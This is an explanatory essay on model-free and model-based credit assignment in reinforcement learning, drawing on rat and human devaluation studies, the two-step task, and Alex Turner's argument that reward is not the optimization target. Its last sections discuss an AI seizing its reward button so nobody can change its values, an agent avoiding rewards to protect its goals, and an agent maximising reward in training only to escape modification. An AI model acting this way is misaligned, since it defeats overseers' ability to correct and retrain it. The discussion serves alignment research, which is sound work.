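# Model-free and model-based credit assignment, and the motivations each tends to produce

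## What is credit assignment, and what makes it model-free or model-based?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. Engineers use reinforcement learning to build game players and robot controllers, and to improve language models after their initial training on text.

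Credit assignment is the process by which a learning system determines what to strengthen or weaken after a reward. This is difficult because rewards often come late and don't show which actions led to them. A chess program that wins after sixty moves may receive a single reward, and the learning procedure has to work out which of those moves to make more likely in the next game. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, posed the problem in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists half a dozen later wordings of the problem and finds that researchers agree informally on what credit is but have not settled on a mathematical definition. It also separates temporal credit, which concerns the decisions in a sequence, from structural credit, which concerns the individual parameters inside a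 neural network. The distinction between model-free and model-based learning concerns temporal credit.

A model-free learner strengthens or weakens the actions it took according to the rewards that followed. A model-based learner also has a world model, a learned predictor of what follows from an action, and can use its predictions to assign credit. The two methods might produce agents with different motivations. "Motivation" here means whatever in the agent's computation selects one option over another, and doesn't imply that the agent has feelings. One question is whether learning through a world model makes an agent more likely to represent reward, or predicted outcomes, explicitly and to pursue them.

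### The basic quantities

We can define the terms using a small maze in which an agent stands at a junction. Turning left leads to a room with cheese, which gives a reward of 1.0, and turning right leads to a room with water, which gives a reward of 0.6. Each trip from the junction to the cheese or the water is one episode.

The policy maps situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. An untrained agent might turn left at the junction half the time, so π(left | junction) = 0.5.

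The return is the sum of rewards from some point onward, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.997, a reward that comes a hundred steps later counts about 74% as much. The maze is short enough that γ can be 1, so the return of a left turn is 1.0.

A value function is a learned estimate of expected return. V(s) estimates it for a state, and Q(s, a) estimates it for taking a particular action in that state. After enough trips through the maze, Q(junction, left) settles at 1.0 and Q(junction, right) at 0.6.

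A world model for the same maze would instead store that left leads to the cheese room, that the room contains cheese, and that eating the cheese brings a reward of 1.0. The reward predictor is the part of the model that predicts this reward. Value functions and world models both make predictions, which is one reason people confuse them. But the value of 1.0 stored for turning left records only how much reward to expect, without representing the cheese or the events that lead to it.

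### Two model-free update rules

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, adjusts the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

The symbol θ (theta) stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient term, ∇ ln π(a | s, θ), is the direction to move those parameters to make the action just taken more probable in that state. G is the return that followed the action, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The update makes the action more likely in proportion to the return.

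Suppose the agent keeps one preference score for each turn, converts the scores to probabilities with the standard softmax formula, and starts at even odds with α = 0.1. A left turn, with its return of 1.0, raises the probability of left from 0.50 to about 0.525. A right turn from the same starting point, with its return of 0.6, raises the probability of right to about 0.515. Taking either turn makes it more likely, but over many trips the agent comes to favor left because its higher return produces a larger increase. Most practical versions subtract a baseline from G, typically an estimate of the usual return. With a baseline of 0.8, the average return at even odds, the update for a right turn uses 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so right becomes less likely.

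This way of assigning credit is crude. Pignatelli and colleagues describe an environment in which only the first action determines whether the agent reaches the reward, although the agent goes on choosing between two actions at every later step. After a successful episode, basic REINFORCE strengthens the irrelevant later choices along with the first one. The error averages out only over repeated episodes in which those later choices accompany failure as well as success.

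Temporal-difference learning adjusts value estimates, and its one-step form does not have to wait for the episode to end:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The agent has moved from state s to state s′ and received reward r. The sum r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the value of s, combining the actual reward with the current estimate for the next state, discounted by γ. Subtracting the old estimate V(s) gives the temporal-difference error, and the rule adds a fraction α of that error to V(s). Researchers call this bootstrapping because it uses one estimate to correct another.

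Credit therefore travels backwards one step at a time. If all values in the maze start at zero and α is 0.1, the first trip to the cheese raises the value of the cheese room to 0.1 and leaves the junction at zero. On the second trip the junction's value rises to 0.01, because the cheese room ahead of it now has a value of 0.1. Q-learning applies the same idea to actions, updating Q(s, a) towards r plus the discounted value of the best action available in s′.

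Neither rule contains a prediction of what an untried action would lead to. Both work from executed steps, and this makes them model-free.

### Model-based in training, in acting, or in both

A "model-based" system can use a world model during training, to improve a policy or value function, or when it acts, to compare possible futures before choosing an action. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, by Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, calls the first use background planning and the second decision-time planning. Some systems do both.

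| Method | World model used in training? | World model used when acting? |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, PPO | No; executed trials change the policy | No; the agent samples from its policy |
| Q-learning | No; executed steps change stored action values | No; the agent looks up the highest stored value |
| Dyna | Yes; simulated steps also change the stored values | No; the agent looks up the highest stored value |
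| Dreamer | Yes; the policy learns from imagined trajectories | No; the agent samples from its policy |
| MuZero | Yes; search through a learned model supplies training targets | Yes; tree search before each move |
| AlphaZero | Yes; search through the known rules supplies training targets | Yes; tree search before each move |
| AIXI | There is no policy to train; experience reweights candidate models | Yes; it compares all courses of action up to a horizon |

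PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a descendant of REINFORCE that limits how much one round of updates can change the policy. AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi, and its model is the rules of the game, supplied by its designers. *Applications of Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Brea, 2024) says that MuZero reaches the same level without being given the rules. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a planning agent. It weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, which no real computer can do. The table includes it as the limiting case of an agent that does all its planning at the moment of acting.

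Dreamer combines model-based and model-free elements, so neither label alone describes it well. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) train its policy entirely on trajectories that the world model generates, but they update the policy using REINFORCE with a baseline, which is a model-free rule. When the agent acts in the real environment, it samples actions from the learned policy "without lookahead planning".

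Brea notes that model-based methods typically need fewer interactions with the real environment but more computation. When an agent plans in the background, each decision takes little computation because the agent only looks up a stored answer. But Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ positions, far too many to sweep through, so a Go program does better to search forward from the current position.

Even in a system that uses planning both to train and to act, the two uses can contribute unequally. Hamrick and colleagues removed parts of MuZero's planning on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Go on a small board. They scored each variant on a scale where 0% was an untrained policy and 100% was the full system. Agents that searched throughout training but acted without search in the final test scored a median of 90.3%. A variant that used only one step of lookahead for its training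 targets, and no search to choose actions, reached 46.7%. Search in the final test still mattered a good deal in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. On the other tasks, the trained network kept most of the benefit of planning without searching again.

### What happens when the cheese loses its worth

Suppose the agent finishes training in the maze, and an experimenter then makes the cheese worthless somewhere else. A rat might eat the same cheese in its home cage and fall ill. An artificial agent might receive the cheese outside the maze several times with a reward of 0. The experimenter then returns the agent to the junction and observes which way it turns. Psychologists and computer scientists both use this kind of revaluation test, in which the value of an outcome changes and the agent must choose before it has repeated the old action and seen the new result.

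An agent that plans when it acts uses its model to predict that left leads to cheese, which now brings a reward of 0, and that right leads to water, which still brings 0.6. It therefore turns right on its first trip. This depends on the reward predictor basing its prediction on the cheese itself. If it had learned to rely on the colour of the cheese room's walls, the bad experience elsewhere would have left its prediction at 1.0, and the agent would have turned left.

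A model-free agent has only its stored values, 1.0 for left and 0.6 for right, and nothing that happened outside the maze has touched them. It turns left. Assume that it always takes the action with the higher value, that it updates from the whole return of each episode, and that its learning rate is 0.1. Each fruitless trip then moves the value of turning left a tenth of the way to zero:

1.0 → 0.90 → 0.81 → 0.73 → 0.66 → 0.59

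After five more left turns, the value is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, just below the 0.6 for water, so the agent goes right on the sixth trip.

The figure of five left turns is specific to this rule. Under one-step Q-learning, with turning and eating as separate actions, the disappointment first lowers the value of eating and only later reaches the value of turning, so the same learning rate requires fourteen left turns. Basic REINFORCE does even worse, because the return of 0 after a left turn multiplies the whole update by zero, and the policy does not change until the agent happens to turn right and collects 0.6. Adding a baseline fixes this, but the policy still changes slowly if the probability of turning left is already close to 1, because the gradient term is then close to zero.

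Dyna and Dreamer also turn left at first, because they have a model but do not use it to choose actions. Without more real trips, they change direction only if simulated trips through the revised model have already updated the stored values or the policy.

### Repeating an action, pursuing an outcome, pursuing reward

The model-free agent at the junction is repeating a rewarded action. It chooses left over right because of a number attached to turning left, and the computation does not involve cheese. An observer who saw only the training trips could easily describe the agent as seeking cheese or as seeking reward, because its behaviour during those trips fits all three descriptions equally well.

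Outcome pursuit means choosing actions because the agent predicts they will bring about some state of the world. An experimenter can distinguish it from repetition by restoring the cheese to its old value, swapping the contents of the two rooms, and letting the agent see the swap without making a turn. An agent that repeats its trained action will then go left and find water, while one that pursues cheese will go right.

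An agent that pursues reward also goes right after the swap, since cheese still gives more reward than water. To test whether an agent pursues reward or the things that came with it, we can add a third corridor, ending in a lever that sets the reward signal to 2.0 but delivers no food or drink, and give the agent accurate information about it. An agent that selects actions by their predicted effect on the reward signal takes the third corridor, while an agent that pursues food or drink ignores it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar distinction. He uses the term "reward optimiser" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. AIXI pursues reward by construction, because it is defined to rank actions by expected total reward.

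The planner that turned right when the cheese became worthless is harder to classify. It compared 0 with 0.6, both outputs of its reward predictor. These numbers could be estimates of how good cheese and water are, or forecasts of the reward signal itself, whatever produces it. The revaluation test gives the same result in both cases. Food or drink and reward arrived together on every training trip, so the training data do not determine what the predictor will output for the lever. The planner's choice there depends on how the predictor generalises.

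## What do animals and people pursue under each kind of learning?

Psychologists disagreed about whether animals repeat rewarded actions or pursue outcomes decades before anyone wrote a reinforcement learning program. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response. On his account, a rat trained to press a lever for food presses because seeing the lever triggers pressing, and the rat need not expect anything. Edward Tolman held that the rat learns what its action leads to. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that the two theories make contradictory predictions. If Tolman is right, the rat should press less as soon as it stops wanting the food or learns that pressing no longer brings it. If Thorndike is right, the rat should keep pressing until further presses have gone unrewarded.

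### Latent learning and devaluation

Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known early experiment in 1930. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze of fourteen T-junctions once a day and counted the wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food there and improved only a little. The third group found nothing for ten days, then found food on the eleventh. On the twelfth day, these rats made about as few errors as the rats that had found food from the start. Tolman called this latent learning, because the rats had apparently learned the layout while wandering without reward.

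Neither basic model-free rule can reproduce the sudden improvement. One-step temporal-difference learning would need many more trips to carry the food's value back to the entrance, and updating from the whole return would strengthen that day's wrong turns along with the right ones.

Latent learning suggests that rats store more than action values, but it leaves open whether a well-practised response still depends on what the rat expects to get. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this in 1981 with a revaluation test, usually called outcome devaluation. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then used lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to give each rat an aversion to one of the foods. They let the rats press the lever again but delivered no food, so the rats could not learn anything new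 about the results of pressing. Rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Since both groups had been equally ill, the difference must have come from a memory of which food the lever produced.

A gentler version of the test makes the animal full instead of ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice drank freely for 45 minutes before the test, either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different one. After limited training, they pressed less after drinking the earned flavour than after drinking the other one.

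Adams later found that the effect depends on practice. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed the lever less after the experimenters devalued the food, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it changes in this test and habitual if it does not. In the terms used for the maze, moderately trained rats pursue an outcome, and overtrained rats repeat a rewarded action.

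Later experiments show that the number of repetitions alone doesn't determine whether a rat acts from habit. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats pressing for alcohol still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, although individual animals varied. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devaluation had no reliable effect after two or eight sessions of training but had a clear effect after sixteen. The way the experimenter presents the lever also matters. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial, and rats that had been sensitive to devaluation after one session quickly became insensitive.

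### Habit as stored value, goal-directed action as search

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) connected this psychology to reinforcement learning. It identified habit with model-free learning from stored values, and goal-directed action with a search through a learned tree of situations and consequences. On this account, overtrained and moderately trained rats differ after devaluation for the same reason the two agents in the cheese maze do.

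An animal with both systems needs a way to settle disagreements between them. Daw and colleagues proposed that the animal uses whichever system's estimate of an action's value is less uncertain. Early in training, the search is less uncertain because one new experience immediately changes its estimates throughout the tree, whereas temporal-difference learning passes the same information back slowly. The stored values become more accurate with practice. A real search also has to skip some branches, and the resulting errors accumulate with every step it looks ahead. For an action several steps from the food, looking up a stored value therefore eventually becomes more reliable than searching.

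This explains some exceptions to the overtraining effect. After pressing the lever, a rat must still go to the magazine, the compartment where the food arrives. Going to the magazine is only one step from eating, so in the simulations the search still controlled it after long training, while the stored value came to control lever pressing. When rats learn two actions for two different foods, they get less experience with each, so the stored values stay uncertain. Overtrained rats in such experiments do remain sensitive to devaluation. The evidence on magazine entry is weaker, since the effect Daw and colleagues describe was significant only when they pooled several groups of animals. Their theory also has trouble explaining rats that ignore devaluation after two sessions, because in all their simulations the search was more certain early in training.

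The best evidence that the two processes are separable comes from brain damage that disables one and leaves the other working. Overtrained rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, learn the task fairly normally but stay sensitive to devaluation. Lesions in the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, remove that sensitivity even after moderate training.

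### Why habits are hard to produce in people

For years, only one laboratory study had shown that overtraining can produce habits in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people trained for three days to press keys for snacks kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people trained for one day cut back.

In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe five failed attempts to produce this effect. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times, before the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. In another, which closely followed Tricomi's design, participants worked for M&Ms and popcorn. Those who trained for one day pressed 2,105 times on average and those who trained for three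 days pressed 11,407 times, yet both groups reduced their pressing for the unwanted snack equally. A Bayesian comparison gave moderate evidence that the extra training made no difference.

De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy adults may form habits but easily override them when they have time to think. Experiments support this. People make the practised response when they must respond very quickly, but the same people choose the response that suits their current goal when they have longer to prepare.

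Other teams that repeated Tricomi's experiment also found no effect of overtraining, but they found that most participants kept pressing for the devalued snack even after a single day of training. They concluded that the task produces habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggested more simply that people who are full of M&Ms may still want to take some home. They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. Of the 52 people who trained for three days, 40 clearly adjusted their behaviour, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one day. The group that trained longer was therefore slightly more flexible, which is the reverse of the overtraining effect.

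The participants who seemed habitual were more likely to have misunderstood which outcome had lost its value. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the earlier snack experiments, they again found more apparent habits where devaluation had worked poorly. Their statistics only weakly favour the conclusion that training length has no effect on sensitivity to devaluation, so a small effect remains possible. But their study shows a general weakness of revaluation tests, which is that a subject that keeps responding might be repeating a rewarded action or might still want the outcome.

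### The two-step task

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a task that measures both kinds of learning in the same person over many choices. The participant first picks one of two options, A or B. Option A leads to state X on 70% of trials and to state Y on the other 30%, and option B has the opposite odds. In either state, the participant then picks between two more options, each with a probability of giving a reward that drifts slowly during the session.

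The most informative trials are those on which an unlikely transition comes before a reward. Suppose a participant picks A, lands in Y and wins. To keep the arithmetic short, give each state a single value, start all values at 0.5, and let the learner move a value one fifth of the way towards each result, where a win counts as 1. A model-free learner raises the value of A, the option it chose, to 0.6. Option B stays at 0.5, so the learner becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner raises the value of state Y to 0.6 and works out the options from the transition odds:

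A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

It becomes more likely to switch to B, because B is the better way to reach Y. The same reasoning, which *Active inference and the two-step task* also sets out, covers the other cases:

| After choosing A | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Leans towards A | Leans towards A |
| Rare transition, reward | Leans towards A | Leans towards B |
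| Common transition, no reward | Leans towards B | Leans towards B |
| Rare transition, no reward | Leans towards B | Leans towards A |

Daw and colleagues found that people combine model-free and model-based learning. Participants tended to repeat a rewarded first choice whether the transition was common or rare, as a model-free learner would, but they did so more often after common transitions. Many later experiments gave the same result, and researchers came to treat it as evidence that both systems operate in parallel in healthy adults.

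Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came to doubt this after their participants behaved in a way that neither kind of learning could explain. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they describe trying to reduce confusion by replacing abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about causes and effects in a physical system. With the new instructions, all evidence of model-free learning disappeared. Their full study, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), adds simulations in which a purely model-based learner with a mistaken picture of the task looks like a mixture of the two systems. They also found that many participants misunderstand the task.

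Some model-free strategies can also be mistaken for model-based ones in certain versions of the task, as Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed with simulations in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. A recent study, *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, found no sign of model-based planning in the two-step task in either the patients with this damage or the comparison groups, although all the groups scored above chance. The original task gives people little incentive to plan, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out, and this may be one reason the findings differ. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, report that people shift between the two kinds of control depending on what the environment demands.

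Studies that compare the two-step task with devaluation support linking model-based learning to goal-directed behavior, but not linking model-free learning to habit. De Wit and colleagues describe two studies in which the same people did both tests. People who scored as more model-based in the two-step task adjusted better when an outcome lost its value. Model-free scores did not predict behavior after devaluation, although a measure of habit should have.

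### When the two kinds of learning work together

Model-free and model-based processes can also work together. In a 2019 study by Rani Moran and colleagues, participants received an outcome without at first knowing which of two lotteries had produced it. Later information let them work out which lottery was responsible, and that lottery then got most of the model-free credit. A world model had therefore determined which action tendency the reward strengthened.

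Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris studied a different combination in 2015, in which people choose a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. Their task resembled the two-step task, but offered several actions that usually led to the same intermediate state. On the critical trials, a participant aimed for one state, landed by chance in another, won a reward there, and then had to choose among different actions. People tended to pick an action that led to the state they had originally aimed for. Simple model-free learning would not favour an action the person had not just taken, and a planner would have aimed for the state where the reward arrived, so the reward seems to have strengthened the tendency to choose the original goal.

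An agent built this way would find a new route if someone blocked the old one, and this flexibility would make it look as if it were pursuing an outcome. But it could keep choosing that outcome because doing so had been rewarded before, even after the outcome had stopped being worth reaching.

Cushman had earlier applied the division to moral judgement, proposing in 2013 that model-free learning attaches value to acts and model-based learning attaches value to outcomes. Many people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others, but accept flipping a switch to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead. On Cushman's account, past experience has given pushing people a negative value, which remains even when pushing would save lives, but has not given flipping a switch a negative value. A 2012 experiment by Cushman and his colleagues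 fits the proposal. Volunteers showed physical signs of stress when they pretended to hurt someone, for example by firing a disabled gun, although they knew that nobody would be harmed.

In 2016, Alisabeth Ayars objected that people learn to dislike many acts without judging them immoral, so a learned aversion cannot be all there is to a moral judgement. She also found little evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment judge the same act differently, which is one of the account's central predictions. In Cushman's experiment with Morris, a model-free process attached value to a goal, which is a represented outcome, so the pairing of acts with model-free learning and outcomes with model-based learning is at best a tendency.

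### How an outcome gets its value

A rat that plans must know what its action produces and how much that outcome is worth. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that a rat's estimate of the worth can be out of date even when the rat knows what the action produces. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher who studies motivation in the brain, summarises their experiment in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested them when they were thirsty and no longer hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had drunk the sugar water while thirsty, before they ever saw the lever, pressed it much more.

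The rats had to experience the drink in the new bodily state before their planned actions reflected its new value. Dickinson and Balleine called this incentive learning. Experience from long before the experiment can also affect the result. With very dilute sugar water, rats adjusted immediately, perhaps because it tasted like the plain water they had often drunk when thirsty.

An action's distance from the outcome also affects whether it reflects the outcome's current value. Rats that had trained while hungry pressed the lever just as often when full, but did not then open the flap over the food. Dickinson noticed something similar in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon and vomited that evening after drinking too much wine. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, still acting on its old value, and felt sick only when he came close to the stalls.

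In other experiments, animals adjust to a new need without any such experience. In one, published by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge in 2013, a small metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound for eight seconds, and a device then squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then injected them with drugs that produce a strong craving for salt, which these rats had never felt before. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and gnawed it, although they had received no salt water since the injection.

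Stored values cannot explain this, because every previous encounter with the lever had been unpleasant. Planning is a poor explanation too, because the lever had never controlled the water and, as Byrnes notes in a later comment on *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), gnawing it achieved nothing. He thinks an innate circuit makes the expectation of salt attractive whenever the body lacks salt. He allows that the rats may instead have sometimes been slightly short of salt before and generalised from that experience.

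An experiment Dickinson and a colleague published in 1983 shows how easily such an effect could be mistaken for planning. For some rats, pressing a lever opened a door to salt water, while a door to plain water opened at random. For the others, the arrangement was reversed. When the experimenters made all the rats crave salt, pressing increased equally in both groups. The craving had made the rats more active without directing them to the action that had produced salt. An experimenter who tested only the first group would probably have concluded that those rats were pressing to get salt. Adams and Dickinson's use of a second, free food guards against this kind of error.

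Byrnes uses these experiments to criticise the term "model-based", which researchers apply both to plans that rely on a learned picture of the world and to innate responses such as the craving for salt. He thinks the two work by entirely different means. He also objects to calling habits model-free, because he argues that the cortex is always modelling something, whether a person is thinking of walking to the shop for sweets or of biting a nail. The salt experiments support his first objection. His second is harder to test, because it depends on a theory of the cortex that the lesion results neither confirm nor rule out. Those results show that habits and plans rely on different brain regions, but a habit could still involve a model that represents the action and leaves out its consequences.

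None of these experiments separates the pursuit of food from the pursuit of reward in the engineer's sense, which is a number that a reinforcement learning agent receives through a separate channel. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that animals have no obvious equivalent. An animal receives tastes, warmth and other sensations and has to work out their value from its own condition. They add that researchers studying devaluation have mostly examined how animals learn what causes what, and have said little about how an outcome loses its value in the first place.

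Juechems and Summerfield favour a theory in which animals try to bring internal states such as hydration closer to desired levels. For a thirsty animal, a drink's value is the amount by which it reduces the gap between current and desired hydration. This is equivalent to treating the volume of water as reward while the animal is far from its desired level, but not as its thirst is satisfied. On this theory, a rat that works for water might be pursuing the drink, the relief of thirst, or whatever signal its brain produces in response. Letting the rat drink its fill beforehand reduces the value of all three.

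## Does rewarding executed behaviour produce an agent that wants reward?

An artificial agent receives its reward as a separate number, so we can ask whether the agent works for that number or for the things that earn it. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) argues that a trained agent will not necessarily try to maximise reward, even though textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise it. Many readers infer from the textbook description that the agent will, as Turner himself did during his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning.

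Turner thought that reinforcement learning would not generally produce reward optimisers, which he defined as agents that reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. This definition depends only on an agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally. He did expect intelligent agents to care about reward as a weaker, secondary value. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the post to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which excludes planning systems such as AlphaZero. He wrote in the original post that he had considered a few model-based designs and thought the main lessons would apply to them too.

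### From rewarded actions to motivations

Turner starts from the premise that reward makes a network more likely to take certain kinds of action in certain kinds of situation. He gives the example of someone eating pizza with friends. Before the first bite, the person thinks that the shop is nearby, that seeing their friends will be fun, and that they should raise the slice to their mouth. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment makes such thoughts more likely next time. If the person had instead been thinking that pizza would activate their reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought. Turner accepts that this could lead someone to pursue reward for its own sake, but he doesn't expect most agents to begin with such thoughts.

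Turner's main example is an AI that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press delivers reward, which strengthens routines for recognising trash and grabbing it. The AI later learns, correctly, that the button causes these updates, and considers pressing it. Pressing it would make the AI more likely to press it again, but Turner sees no reason why it would start, because its training has never strengthened decisions aimed at causing updates. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the post, said the AI might still want to control the button so that nobody could change its values. Seizing the button would therefore not prove that an AI wanted reward.

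One objection is that an AI might think early in training that putting trash away leads to reward, and training might strengthen that thought. Turner replied that if the room had blue walls, the AI could just as well think that putting trash away leads to seeing a blue wall, and that nobody expects it to end up pursuing blue walls. He later withdrew this reply for language models, which already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins.

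A small calculation shows why it matters when an agent starts to predict reward. Suppose a cleaning robot considers one proposed action at a time and either carries it out or rejects it. Its network computes two features. T is 1 if the action would put trash in the can and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 if the action would bring reward and 0 otherwise. The probability of carrying out the action is

p = σ(w_T T + w_R R)

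where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the weights w_T and w_R set how much each feature influences the decision. The robot starts with w_T = 1 and w_R = 0, so it ignores its prediction of reward. It then puts some trash in the can and receives a reward of 1. REINFORCE adds α(1 − p) to the weight of each feature that was present. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.73, both weights rise by 0.027.

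The prediction of reward played no part in the decision but received as much credit as the prediction about trash. Turner's post originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it is not true of policy gradients in general. The gradient also strengthens connections that would have made the action more likely, even if they did not produce it.

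If the robot succeeds about 750 times, always with T and R both equal to 1, the weights reach roughly w_T = 3 and w_R = 2. It then responds to new proposals as follows:

| Proposed action | T | R | Probability of carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put trash in the can while the person watches | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| Put trash in the can with nobody watching | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| Press the reward button | 0 | 1 | 88% |

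The robot is not a reward optimiser, because it is slightly more willing to do the task without reward than to get reward without doing the task. But it would usually press the button if it had the chance, contrary to what Turner expects of the trash-collecting AI. The result changes if the network starts computing R only after w_T has reached 3. By then the robot carries out 95% of trash-related actions, so 1 − p is small and each success adds little to either weight. w_R needs about 5,400 more successes to reach 2. This supports Turner's view that goals formed before an agent can predict reward have an early advantage. Real networks have many more features and share weights between them, so the calculation illustrates the update rule but does not predict how a trained system will behave.

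### Why selection for reward is not enough

Turner argues that training need not produce reward optimisers, because selecting for agents that get a lot of reward also selects for whatever accompanies reward. Suppose an agent receives reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then equally favours agents that pursue reward, the goal or red objects. Similarly, if the robot's network had a third feature for blue walls that was always present, that feature's weight would rise by exactly as much as the other two.

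Turner also compares training to evolution. Evolution selected people for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well they spread copies of their genes, but it didn't produce people whose overriding aim is to spread them. Selecting for something therefore doesn't always produce an agent that pursues it, though this doesn't show that reward optimisers are unlikely. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful grandchildren, and that further selection would probably strengthen it.

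Human attitudes to reward within a single lifetime are also hard to interpret. Turner thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, and he calls human interest in reward the strongest remaining evidence that agents can come to value it. However, he says he does not know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal. Christiano thinks humans are weak evidence either way, because human brains seem to do much more than learn from reward.

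### An agent that protects its goals

Turner also argues that once an agent has other goals, it has reason to avoid becoming a reward optimiser. An AI that wants trash put away can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button again and then put away less trash, so it doesn't press it. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason. Byrnes made the same comparison in the comments on the post, and added that an agent with some control over its own experience could deliberately avoid situations in which it would be rewarded for something other than doing the task.

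This part of the argument requires a much more capable agent than the robot. The agent has to understand how training changes it, predict the effect of a particular reward, and control its actions well enough to avoid that reward. It must also have acquired its other goals first. Turner accepts that hitting the button by accident early in training would make an agent more likely to hit it again, so he proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the consequences.

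An agent can also seek reward to protect its existing goals. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply to Turner, describes a thought experiment in which aliens train a captive human to predict alien text. After every wrong answer, they operate on the captive's brain to make the right answer more likely. The captive notices that an instructor has left the answers in view and copies them, wanting a high score only to avoid surgery and get out of training. An AI with goals unrelated to reward could similarly get as much reward as possible during training so that training changes it less. Its behaviour in training could look exactly like that of an agent that valued reward for its own sake.

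### Why the convergence theorems do not refute Turner

Researchers have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find a policy that gets the most reward possible. If these theorems applied to real agents, they would be a serious problem for Turner's argument. His example is an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Value iteration repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of the states that can follow it. Applied to the whole world, it would carry the drug's high value back step by step to the agent's current state, and the agent would set off to get the drug.

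*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem of this kind for the methods Turner discusses. It covers a policy that stores a separate set of softmax preferences for every state. If the learner follows the exact gradient in small enough steps, its value in every state approaches the best possible value as training continues indefinitely. The proof assumes that training episodes have a nonzero probability of starting in each state. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei and colleagues, 2020) makes the same assumption under the name "sufficient exploration".

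The assumption is needed because a policy that never reaches a rewarding state has a gradient of zero, however poor it is. A policy that rarely reaches one has almost the same problem. Suppose an agent must choose correctly among four options twenty times in a row to earn a reward. Choosing at random, it will succeed about once in a trillion attempts, and until it does, every gradient it estimates from its own trials will be zero.

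No real agent can start from every possible state. Turner adds that an AI would soon destroy itself if it tried every action at least once, so developers will not build agents that explore this way. An agent that never tries pressing its reward button gets no update for pressing it. Turner accepts that an agent would learn to press the button if training forced it to experience the rewards of doing so.

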